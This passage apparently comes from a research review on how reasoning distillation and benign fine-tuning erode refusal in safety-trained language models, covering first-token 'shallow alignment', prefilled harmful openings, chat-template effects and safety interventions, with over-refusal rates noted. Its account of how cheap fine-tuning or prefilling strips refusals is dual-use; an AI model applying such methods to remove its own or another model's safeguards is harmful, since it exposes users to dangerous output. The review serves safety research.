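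Those 20 examples make up only 0.2% of the set, but each may change the student considerably, because SFT makes the largest updates on words to which the starting model assigns low probability, such as the opening of a compliant answer to a harmful request. Each additional pass through the data would train the student on these examples again.

Many pipelines also ask the teacher again when an answer fails. *RARE* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of models for medicine, law and finance, allowed up to eight attempts per question. Tian, Ji and colleagues repeated each query until a response reached the required score. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication projects, reports that Zhao, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write new reasoning for samples in their dataset that had failed verification.

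In the hypothetical set, suppose the teacher refuses each of the 200 harmful prompts with probability 0.9, independently on each attempt. The chance of at least one compliant answer in eight attempts is $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$, so the developer would collect about 114 harmful answers instead of the 20 expected from a single attempt. The real number would probably be lower, since a teacher may refuse the worst requests every time. Dropping failures removes most harmful prompts from the dataset along with their refusals. Resampling is still riskier, because it retries those prompts until the teacher complies or the attempts run out.

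If the developer instead removes all 200 harmful prompts at the start, the student sees 9,800 harmless examples and no harmful compliance. Training can then change how the student responds to harmful requests only because the same weights process all prompts. Both sets contain zero refusals, so a developer who counted only refusals could not tell them apart.

### What the real datasets contain

The documented datasets range from almost pure mathematics and code to broad mixtures with a large share of general chat.

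| Dataset | Size | Prompts | Selection of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 1,000 | Mathematics, science and puzzles | Formatting checks and a preference for long traces; wrong answers kept |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 114,000 | 89,000 mathematics, 20,000 code, 4,000 science, 1,000 puzzles | Answer matching and unit tests |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 code, 100,000 science | None; the filters act on questions |
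| DeepSeek-R1's supervised set | About 800,000 | About 600,000 reasoning; about 200,000 writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks | Correct answers only, for the reasoning part |
| AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled | 1.4 million | 29.3% mathematics, 24.3% coding, 22.2% information seeking, the rest mixed | Reference answers, test cases, quality judges and format rules |
| AM-Thinking distillations | 1.89 million queries | 41.8% general chat, 29.5% mathematics, 17.1% code, the rest science and instruction following | Resampling until the score reaches 0.9, then further checks |
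| DASD | 448,000 | Mathematics, code, science and instruction following | Length, structure and repetition checks |

The two datasets whose names begin with AM come from a research team at the Chinese property company Beike. Zhao, Wang and colleagues built the first, and Tian, Ji and colleagues built the second.

None of the papers behind these datasets reports how many refusals the filters discarded. Muennighoff and colleagues come closest, reporting how many questions remained after each stage. They started with 59,029 and had 54,116 left after removing those with interface errors, 51,581 after formatting checks, 24,496 after removing questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and 1,000 after the final selection. The choice of grader also affects how much is discarded. When Guha and colleagues replaced a language-model judge with a stricter program for checking mathematics,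 OpenThoughts-114K shrank to 83,000 examples.

For s1K and the OpenThoughts sets, the number of refusals is probably close to zero because the questions contained so little for the teachers to refuse. The broader mixtures are more worrying. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly filter harmful instructions or responses out of AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, and they took its general prompts from large public chat collections. Harmful requests may therefore have remained while the quality judges removed some of the refusals. DASD's developers took their instruction-following prompts from this dataset and generated new answers with a different teacher, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so any harmful requests could have carried over.

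DeepSeek's mixture could have kept some refusals. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the developers kept only correct responses for the reasoning part. For the general material reused from DeepSeek-V3, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that an earlier model, V2.5, wrote the responses and human annotators checked their accuracy. Unlike a program that compares numbers, an annotator can recognize that a refusal is the right answer. Surviving refusals would fit the small safety loss in R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained on this mixture, but without a count of them this is a guess.

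### Can missing refusals cause the loss?

A missing example has no effect on the weights. To a first approximation, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's log-probability of a refusal $r$ to a harmful prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta \log q_\theta(r\mid x') \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(r\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta).$$

The first gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(r\mid x')$, is the direction in weight space that makes the refusal more likely. The second is the direction that increases the training loss, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the refusal's probability stays the same even though the training set contains no refusals. It falls only if training on the examples in the set moves the weights against the first gradient. Refusals in the training data would have added updates in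 the other direction.

The 20 harmful answers in the filtered hypothetical set could weaken the student's refusals. But harmful answers cannot be the general explanation, because s1.1's refusals on StrongREJECT fell by 46 points after training on questions that included almost no harmful requests. Correctness filtering did not cause that drop either, since Muennighoff and colleagues' grader judged only 63.0% of the solutions in the s1.1 training set correct.

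The OpenThinker models also refused harmful prompts less often, even when their training answers were not filtered. In Guha and colleagues' safety tests, GPT-4o scored answers to 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, and the harmfulness rate was the share that received the worst score. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a rate of 14.5%. The rate was 36.8% for the student trained on OpenThoughts-114K, whose answers had passed verification, 42.8% for the second-generation student, trained on a mixture of verified and unverified answers, and 55.5% for the third, trained with no answer filter.

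If verification were the main cause, the first of these students should have lost the most. The figures show that a large loss can happen without verification. They don't show that verification protects refusal, because the datasets also grew roughly tenfold, the questions changed, and the third generation had a different teacher, QwQ-32B.

An early experiment suggests that refusal-free training need not cause a large loss of safety. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,750 examples, none of them about safety. The examples were long mathematical solutions distilled from OpenAI's o1 models and Chinese translations of those solutions. The researchers then tested the student on 200 questions from each of three safety benchmarks, and another model judged whether the answers were safe.

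| Benchmark | Safe answers before | Safe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Flames | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| DiaSafety | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| WildSafety | 92.0% | 86.5% |
| Average | 94.3% | 93.0% |

The drop on WildSafety is 11 questions out of 200, and some of it could be chance. The researchers attribute it to the lack of explicit safety data, but that lack caused no visible harm on the other two benchmarks. This student was trained on about ten times as many refusal-free examples as s1.1 was, and apparently lost much less safety.

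The tests were different, though, and partly measured something other than refusal. In one Flames question, a user asks about keeping an electric bicycle in an apartment corridor. The starting model gave advice on locks and cameras, while the student first warned about the fire risk of charging the bicycle there. The student's answer is better safety advice, but it is little evidence of whether the student would decline to help with a crime. Size may also matter, since this student and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the other student with a small loss in safety, both have at least 70 billion parameters.

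*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) offers a more closely matched comparison on a narrower behavior. The researchers compared distilled students with models fine-tuned on human-written answers, using the same hardware and software for four model families. The test questions invited a stereotype, and the safe response was to abstain. Because a model can change its answer by chance, the researchers also resampled a reference model to measure how often it answered questions it had first refused.

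Where the reference refused reliably, training on either distilled or human-written data replaced refusals with definite answers many times as often as resampling did, and distillation replaced more of them. The new answers contradicted the stereotype almost as often as they matched it, which suggests that the models had become more likely to answer rather than more prejudiced. If the two training sets were equally free of refusals, some other difference in their text must explain why distillation replaced more.

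### The missing experiment

The best test would change only the answer filter, keep the prompts fixed and measure refusal. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. Several teams have made the comparison for capabilities:

- *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports training GLM-4.6 on 1,181 queries with and without a filter on the answers. The average score was 0.421 with the filter and 0.205 without it, compared with 0.405 before training.
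- *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found the reverse. With 16 teacher responses per question in the filtered condition, students did worse when the responses had to be correct.
- Zhang, Khan and colleagues found small differences on text tasks. Average accuracy was 42.8% with no selection, 44.7% with a correctness filter and 41.0% with a judge.
- Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and trained students on 31,600 of the answers that remained. For mathematics data, a random selection scored 41.6 on average and selection by a GPT verifier scored 40.0.

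Guha and colleagues also trained 7B and 32B students on an unverified version of OpenThoughts-114K. Verification lowered the average reasoning score from 45.0 to 41.9 at 7B but raised it from 62.1 to 64.5 at 32B. Their safety tests included the 7B student trained on verified data but not the one trained on unverified data. Running HarmBench on both would be an easy first step, but it would mainly measure the effect of wrong answers, since there were probably few refusals for verification to remove.

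A more informative experiment would start from a prompt pool like the hypothetical one, with a known number of harmful requests. The researchers would collect one teacher answer per prompt and train three students from the same safety-trained starting model. The first would be trained on every answer, including the 180 refusals and the 20 harmful answers. The second would be trained on the filter's output, which includes the 20 harmful answers but no refusals. The third would be trained only on harmless prompts and their answers. Extra harmless examples would keep the three sets the same size.

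The gap between the first two students would measure how much the refusals protect safety, and the gap between the second and third would measure the damage from harmful answers left in the data. Any loss of safety in the third student would come from the harmless examples. Adding safety examples to an existing dataset tests only the first effect, because a remedy can work without showing what caused the loss. RLVR on equally harmless prompts would complement the third condition, because it also supplies no refusals but trains the student on its own text.

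## Overwriting the first tokens of a refusal

A lack of refusals in the training data cannot weaken refusal by itself, so something in the harmless text must do it. According to the first-token explanation, the student learns to begin with the teacher's usual openings instead of "I cannot".

### Benign fine-tuning as a precedent

Researchers had seen harmless data weaken refusal before reasoning distillation became common. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it answer nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples written to teach obedience, with no toxic content, had much the same effect. Ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusal,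 but less. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, also found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in newer Llama and Qwen models.

The 2023 study suggested that the loss may occur because the models forget their safety training or because training for helpfulness works against harmlessness. Neither explanation predicts where in an answer the damage should appear.

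### Shallow alignment

The first-token explanation dates from 2024, when Qi and colleagues described the underlying weakness as shallow safety alignment. On their harmful test instructions, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Those openings strongly affect even models without safety training. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models how a sentence with that beginning usually continues.

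Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful answers on its own, but when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer harmfully 42.1% of the time. Supplying 40 tokens raised the rate to 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the effect.

Qi and colleagues also compared each chat model with its pretrained version, one token at a time. They took a harmful answer $y$ to each instruction $x$ and computed, at every position $t$,

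$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q_{\text{pre}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5. However, this measure covers every difference between the two models, including style. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the pretrained model favored were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The experiments with supplied openings are therefore more direct evidence about refusal.

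Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training data. People who write demonstrations do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. Bach and colleagues add that early tokens influence every later prediction, which gives them stronger training signals. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to autoregressive consistency, roughly a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken.

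### How harmless training affects the opening

Because of its chat training, Llama-2-7B-Chat also tended to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Responses in task datasets often omit such openings. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on dialogue summaries (the SAMSum dataset) and database queries, this mismatch produced unusually large gradients at the first few tokens.

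Most of the safety loss came in the first ten updates, when the ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% on the summaries and 13.6% on the queries. After more than 600 updates, it had reached only 25.5% and 14.9%. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the large updates replacing "Sure" also disturb the first tokens of refusals, which occupy the same positions.

To test this, they changed the loss so that it resisted changes to the first five tokens. Let $q_0$ be the starting model and $q_\theta$ the model in training. Their method multiplies the usual gradient at position $t$ by

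$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{q_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A larger $\beta_t$ gives stronger protection. The researchers set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a target token ten times as likely, the gradient shrinks to about 2% of its usual size where $\beta_t = 2$, but only to 89% where $\beta_t = 0.1$.

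They combined this constraint with a warm-up, which raises the learning rate over the first ten updates, and also tested each measure separately. Llama-2-7B-Chat started with an ASR of 1.5%, and the table shows its ASR after each kind of training. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training method | 100 harmful examples | Dialogue summaries | Database queries | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
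| Standard | 88.9% | 23.4% | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| Standard with warm-up | 89.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| First-token constraint | 29.1% | 23.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| First-token constraint with warm-up | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

With harmful data, the constraint made a large difference and warm-up alone made none. With harmless data, warm-up alone prevented nearly all the damage, and the constraint alone didn't help with the summaries. The constraint has no effect on the first update, because $w_t = 1$ while the model is identical to its starting point, so large early steps can do damage before the constraint takes effect. This fits the first-token explanation, since the largest early gradients came from the first tokens. But large early steps could also disturb refusal in other ways, which warm-up would also prevent.

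The same researchers also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse partway through a reply. They used 256 harmful instructions. About half the replies began as harmful answers and then switched to a refusal, and the rest were plain refusals. Standard training on the summaries afterwards raised the attack success rate to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without the earlier training. This suggests that refusals are harder to overwrite when the model has learned to refuse beyond the first tokens, although the plain refusals may have strengthened refusal generally.

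*LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) protects the opening by changing the data instead of the loss. It adds the first six tokens of each training answer to the corresponding prompt, so the model can copy them and training puts less pressure on it to change how it normally begins an answer. Ordinary training on SAMSum reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of safe answers from 99.4% to 69.1%. With the six tokens added to the prompts, the share was 94.9%. In a second version, which puts the phrase "Let's solve this problem." in every prompt and at the start of every answer, it was 96.7%.

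Both versions reduced the shift in the model's probabilities over the first four tokens on harmful prompts, but the shift at tokens five to eight was similar to that under other methods. The model's summaries were almost as good as after ordinary training, so it had still learned the task. This is the best evidence that the opening tokens matter when the training data are harmless.

But protecting the opening prevented less than half of the loss on SAMSum when the harmful prompts included a jailbreak. Ordinary training cut the safe share from 90.3% to 30.6%, and the second version cut it to 56.7%. Liu and colleagues also tested Qi and colleagues' constraint and found almost no benefit on SAMSum, with a safe share of 69.7%. Training without a warm-up would explain this, but that is a guess.

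*DataShield* (2026) also provides correlational evidence, using harmless instruction data that it rated by danger to a model's safety. Training on the 1,000 samples rated most dangerous shifted the model's token probabilities most at the start of its responses to harmful prompts. Training on the 1,000 samples rated least dangerous caused little shift.

The GSM8K results make it harder to apply this explanation to distillation. GSM8K is the closest of these tasks to a reasoning dataset, yet standard training on it raised the ASR by less than two points. The ASR of Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, which was trained at a quarter of the learning rate, also barely changed after training on any of the three harmless tasks. If overwriting the first tokens of a refusal explains the much larger safety losses in reasoning students, training on the start of a reasoning trace must do more damage than training on the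 start of a short solution.

### How "Okay" could replace a refusal

Reasoning traces have unusually uniform openings. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two students of DeepSeek-R1 began the vast majority of their sampled responses to harmful prompts with words such as "Okay" or "Alright". The students presumably learned this from R1's traces, which would mean that nearly all of those traces open the same way. Short mathematics solutions begin in many different ways, so training on them is less likely to teach a model to use one opening for every prompt.

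A hypothetical example illustrates how this habit could spread. Suppose distillation raises the share of mathematics answers that a safety-trained student opens with "Okay" from 1% to 98%. The log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) then rise by 8.5, from about $-4.6$ to $3.9$.

Suppose the student originally opened its answers to harmful requests with a refusal 98% of the time and with "Okay" the other 2%. If the same increase in log-odds applied there, "Okay" would rise to 99% and refusals would fall to 1%, even though the training set contained no harmful requests.

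The effect on refusal depends on what follows each opening. Let $o$ be the share of answers with a refusing opening, $r_1$ the chance that such an answer ends as a refusal, and $r_2$ the chance of a refusal after "Okay":

$$P(\text{refusal}) = o\,r_1 + (1-o)\,r_2.$$

Suppose $r_1 = 0.99$ and $r_2 = 0.55$. Before distillation, the student refuses with probability $0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.55 \approx 0.98$. Afterwards, the probability is $0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.55 \approx 0.55$. It falls even though the student is as likely as before to refuse after each opening.

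If only half the increase in log-odds carried over to harmful requests, the share of responses that open with a refusal would fall to about 41%, and the overall refusal rate to about 73%. The student might instead learn to open with "Okay" only for mathematics, which would leave its responses to harmful requests unchanged, but the actual R1 students also used that opening outside mathematics.

The value of $r_2$ matters as much as the change in openings. The 55% is invented, but it is close to a measured result. When Qi and colleagues supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat avoided completing it harmfully 58% of the time. "Okay" commits a model to much less than five harmful tokens do, so a safety-trained model might refuse more often after it. The change in openings would then explain less of the loss.

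Researchers could test directly whether the student's usual opening explains its lower refusal rate. They would make Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model from which the student s1.1-32B was trained, begin every answer to a harmful request with that opening. If its refusal rate fell from 95% to about 49%, the rate Zhao and colleagues found for the student on StrongREJECT, the opening alone could account for the loss. If it stayed near 95%, distillation must also have changed what the student does after the opening. None of the studies discussed here reports this test.

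### The refusal signal at the first generated token

Yang and colleagues instead looked for the change inside the models, comparing the R1 students with Instruct models from the same families. In each Instruct model, they identified attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that contribute strongly to refusal. They then disabled those heads and computed a refusal vector $v_l$ for each layer $l$ from the resulting changes in the activations.

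The refusal signal at token $t$ is the average projection of the activations $h_{l,t}$ onto these vectors across $L$ layers:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t}\cdot v_l.$$

A higher value means a stronger signal. The vectors came from the Instruct models, so the researchers first checked that the vectors also affected the students. Pushing R1-7B's activations along the vectors lowered its ASR on JailbreakBench from 59% to 27%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 87%. For R1-8B, the same two pushes lowered the ASR from 45% to 21% and raised it to 75%.

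While reading a harmful prompt, the students' signal partly resembled that of the Instruct models. At the first generated token, the Instruct models' signal stayed strong but the students' fell sharply. Yang and colleagues call this onset refusal collapse. To measure it, they calculated how much the gap between the two models, $G_t = S_t^{\text{Instruct}} - S_t^{\text{student}}$, widened from the last prompt token ($t=-1$) to the first generated token ($t=0$), then divided by the average size of the four signals involved.

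Over 100 harmful prompts, the gap widened by 189% of the average signal for R1-8B, 100% for R1-14B and 20% for R1-7B.

The researchers then intervened at that position by either forcing the output to begin with a safety-related word or phrase, or adding the refusal vectors directly to the activations. The table shows the ASR on StrongREJECT, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge.

| Change at the first generated token | R1-7B | R1-8B |
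|---|---|---|
| None | 49.20% | 37.38% |
| "Safety" | 20.13% | 4.47% |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.60% | 10.54% |
| Refusal vectors added | 15.02% | 7.35% |

The single token "Safety" removed 59% of R1-7B's harmful answers and 88% of R1-8B's. The eight-token reminder did slightly worse in both students.

Another experiment supports the idea that position matters. Yang and colleagues trained one artificial token on 1,000 safety examples and changed nothing else in the student. Placing this token at the start of the output cut R1-8B's ASR to 2.2%. A token trained the same way but placed before the user's prompt gave an ASR of 41.9%, slightly worse than with no token.

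### Does the lost opening cause the loss of refusal?

These interventions show that changing the start of the output is an effective way to control refusal. The evidence that distillation weakened refusal in this way is less convincing.

The first token does not determine whether the student refuses. The students' refusals also opened with "Okay" or "Alright", and when Yang and colleagues examined the last layers, these words had risen to the top of the predictions whether or not the student went on to refuse. This is consistent with the explanation, because in the hypothetical example 55% of answers that begin with "Okay" are refusals. But the rest of the trace must then determine which of those answers become refusals.

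Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that changing the first sentence of a reasoning trace can change whether the model refuses. They gave R1-8B different first sentences for a request about identity theft. After "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", all 15 continuations were refusals. After "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1. The two sentences had similar effects in R1-7B.

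The researchers chose prompts whose outcomes varied greatly between traces, so most requests may be less sensitive to wording. Still, the single value $r_2 = 0.55$ could be an average over some openings that almost always lead to refusal and others that almost always lead to compliance. In that case, "first tokens" would have to mean roughly the first sentence of the trace. Other researchers have found that the refusal signal drops at the end of the trace instead.

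The size of the collapse also does not predict how unsafe a student is. R1-7B had by far the smallest drop, 20% compared with 189% for R1-8B, but its ASR was about 12 points higher. Two students from different families are a weak test, and some of R1-7B's harmful answers may come from its starting model. The interventions fit the explanation better, since "Safety" removed a larger share of harmful answers in the student with the larger drop. R1-8B's signal also fell at the first token on harmless prompts, though R1-7B's stayed fairly stable, so part of the drop may mark the start of reasoning on any prompt.

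The comparison models are a more basic problem. Yang and colleagues compared the students with Instruct models, but some students, including R1-8B and R1-7B, apparently started from models without safety training. Yamaguchi and colleagues name the same starting models as DeepSeek does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that R1-7B came from a mathematics model, although they name its Instruct version. The gap at the first token therefore shows how these students differ from related models that had safety training. The students may never have had a strong tendency to open with a refusal that distillation could overwrite.

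The successful interventions don't establish the cause either. Starting its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" made the pretrained Llama-2-7B almost completely safe, even though that model had no safety training to lose. A refusing opening can therefore produce refusals whether or not the lack of one was the original problem.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports a similar asymmetry in the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. Its researchers selected 50 tokens associated with refusal, including "I", "cannot" and "but", and changed their scores at every step of the output. Boosting these tokens cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, but blocking them completely raised it only to 41.5%. Changing the scores of 50 random tokens made almost no difference. The model mostly avoided harmful answers without its usual refusal words, so the strong effect of adding them is weak evidence about the effect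 of losing them.

"Safety" and "Let's think about safety first." both replace "Okay" with an instruction to be careful. With the longer phrase, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 22.4% for R1-8B and from 13.2% to 38.0% for R1-7B. Some of the improvement in ASR therefore came from greater caution in general. Testing a neutral opening such as "First" would separate the effect of removing "Okay" from the effect of adding a warning, but Yang and colleagues do not report such a test.

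Results from Qwen3-8B, another distilled model, suggest that a student can reason before answering and still refuse. Qwen3-8B learned its reasoning from a larger Qwen3 model, without a reinforcement learning stage of its own. It too begins with a reasoning trace, but its ASR on StrongREJECT was only 5.8% in Yang and colleagues' tests. Its training differed from that of the R1 students in many ways, so the comparison cannot show what protected it.

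In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by training three pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions from Qwen3-32B. One version of the data included the teacher's reasoning traces, and the other had the same questions and final solutions without the traces. The attack success rate (ASR) of all three models rose substantially when they were trained with the traces and much less when they were trained without them.

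Neither version contained refusals, and both taught the models to open with something other than "I cannot". If replacing that opening were enough to cause the damage, the two versions should have done similar damage. The opening could still explain the difference, because removing the trace also removes its first words and leaves the more varied openings of ordinary solutions. The thousands of tokens of reasoning after those first words could equally explain it. Training on traces cut down to their first sentence would help separate these possibilities. Ideally, the starting model would be safety-trained, since Ren and colleagues' models had only whatever refusal they had picked up in pretraining.

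## Which harmless examples weaken refusal most

Harmless training examples change more than how a student model's answers begin. If they also teach the student to do whatever a user asks, some should weaken refusal more than others.

### How compliance could spread

A simplified model helps to show why. Suppose a student decides whether to comply with a prompt $x$ by weighing features of it, $\phi(x)$, such as its topic, wording and template. Its probability of complying is $\sigma(w\cdot\phi(x))$, where $w$ holds the weights and $\sigma$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. One training step of size $\eta$ on a harmless prompt $x_i$ with a compliant answer then changes the score of a harmful prompt $x'$ by

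$$\Delta\big(w\cdot\phi(x')\big) = \eta\,(1-p_i)\;\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x').$$

Here $p_i$ is the student's probability of complying with $x_i$ before the step. The change is large when the student would probably have refused the harmless prompt, and when that prompt shares many features with the harmful one.

The value of $1-p_i$ might be 0.001 for a mathematics problem that the student already answers 99.9% of the time, and 0.7 for a harmless request that it would refuse 70% of the time. If both prompts overlapped equally with the harmful one, it would take 700 such mathematics problems to match the effect of that one request. Wang and colleagues found that training on harmless examples the model would at first have refused can make it comply with harmful requests too.

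The formula covers only the decision to comply. SFT also changes the wording, length and style of answers, and those changes may disturb weights that refusal depends on. Harmless data could therefore weaken refusal without directly teaching the student to comply.

### The template experiment

The chat template is a feature that nearly all prompts share in ordinary use. Budathoki and colleagues tested its effect by training students on the same harmless data with and without it. They used three teacher-student pairs, all safety-trained chat models:

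- LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct taught LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct.
- Gemma-2-9B-IT taught Gemma-2-2B-IT.
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

The training data were 11,435 examples from Dolly-15k, a set of everyday instructions with answers written by people. Half the loss came from these answers and half from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They tested every student with the standard chat template, regardless of the training format.

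The table shows the ASR on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. It also includes students trained by SFT on the Dolly answers, without a teacher.

| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled, non-chat | Distilled, chat | SFT, non-chat | SFT, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| LLaMA, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
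| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 17.8% or 28.7% | 53.2% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation with the chat template left every student less safe than distillation without it. The largest difference was on SORRY-Bench, where Gemma's attack success rate (ASR) rose by 35.32 percentage points with the template and 3.14 without it. On HarmBench, LLaMA's ASR rose by 27.57 points with the template and 17.63 without it. Using the template also did more damage than omitting it when Budathoki and colleagues replaced forward KL with reverse KL.

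LLaMA's 17.63-point rise in ASR is the only large increase among the students distilled without the template, and it may not be typical. With reverse KL, the non-chat LLaMA student's ASR was 12.56%, close to its starting value. Plain SFT without the template also left ASR almost unchanged. The rise may therefore depend on forward KL or come from an unusual training run.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) weakened refusal even without a teacher. With the chat template, SFT raised the attack success rate (ASR) slightly more than distillation did for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and for Qwen on both benchmarks. Distillation was clearly worse only for LLaMA and Gemma on HarmBench. SFT also weakened refusal in larger models. Gemma-2-9B-IT's ASR on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.05% to 46.36% after SFT with the template, but only to 12.58% without it.

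Some of the SFT figures may be unreliable. Budathoki and colleagues give two different SORRY-Bench values for the Gemma student trained by SFT without the template, so the table shows both. The higher value is identical to a LLaMA result and may be a copying error. Some SFT scores on the AdvBench and JailbreakBench benchmarks also appear to be fractions in a column of percentages.

### Whose template matters?

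In distillation, the teacher and the student each process the training text, so a developer can give them different templates. Budathoki and colleagues tried all four combinations for Gemma and LLaMA. The table shows the change in ASR in percentage points.

| Student's template | Teacher's template | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | LLaMA, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
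| Non-chat | Non-chat | +3.14 | +2.69 | +0.64 | +17.63 |
| Non-chat | Chat | +0.86 | +0.94 | −0.36 | −0.74 |
| Chat | Non-chat | +2.29 | +1.19 | +1.61 | +1.26 |
| Chat | Chat | +35.32 | +8.00 | +4.14 | +27.57 |

Most of the safety loss appeared only when both the teacher and the student used the chat template, so the combination matters much more than the student's template alone. The researchers conclude that the student's template is the main driver, because using the chat template only for the student did slightly more damage than using it only for the teacher, but those differences are at most two points.

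The SFT results make this harder to explain. When only the student used the chat template, half its loss still came from Dolly answers in chat format. Training on those answers alone had raised Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench by 37 points, yet here it rose by only 2.29. The teacher's probabilities may have kept the student close to its original behavior, or the mismatch may have stopped it from learning much. Scores for ordinary instruction following would help decide between these explanations, but Budathoki and colleagues don't report them for the mismatched pairs.

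They do report such scores for students trained on a mixture of formats. They use ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a student's answers and reference answers, so the scores partly reflect how closely the student copies the references' style.

| Share of examples in chat format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench ASR | Gemma, ROUGE-L | LLaMA, HarmBench ASR | LLaMA, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.2% | 23.6 | 29.8% | 24.8 |
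| 50% | 38.9% | 29.6 | 23.1% | 28.6 |
| 80% | 44.4% | 30.2 | 24.5% | 28.7 |
| 100% | 51.4% | 30.2 | 39.8% | 29.0 |

Gemma's ASR rises steadily as the share of chat examples grows. LLaMA's ASR on HarmBench falls and then rises, which contradicts Budathoki and colleagues' statement that mixing never brings the ASR below the non-chat level. If LLaMA's non-chat value were close to the 12.56% measured with reverse KL, LLaMA's ASR would also rise at every step.

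With half the examples in chat format, Gemma had 93% of the ROUGE-L gain from full chat training and 65% of the rise in ASR. Mixing formats therefore gave up little of the gain and avoided about a third of the damage. Budathoki and colleagues describe safety as more sensitive than utility to the share of chat examples, but ROUGE-L and ASR points are different units, so it is fairer to compare the share of each total change.

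### Matching training to use

Non-chat training may seem safer because the test used a different format from the training. Budathoki and colleagues also tested the students without the chat template. There, the non-chat students' SORRY-Bench ASR was higher than the starting model's by 15.46 points for LLaMA, 21.07 for Gemma and 12.73 for Qwen. With the chat template, their ASR had changed by only +0.64, +3.14 and −1.36 points. The training had weakened refusal, but mostly in the format used for training.

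Results on HarmBench are less consistent. Without the chat template, the non-chat Gemma student's ASR was 17.06 points higher than its starting model's, but Qwen's was only 4.50 points higher and LLaMA's was 2.13 points lower.

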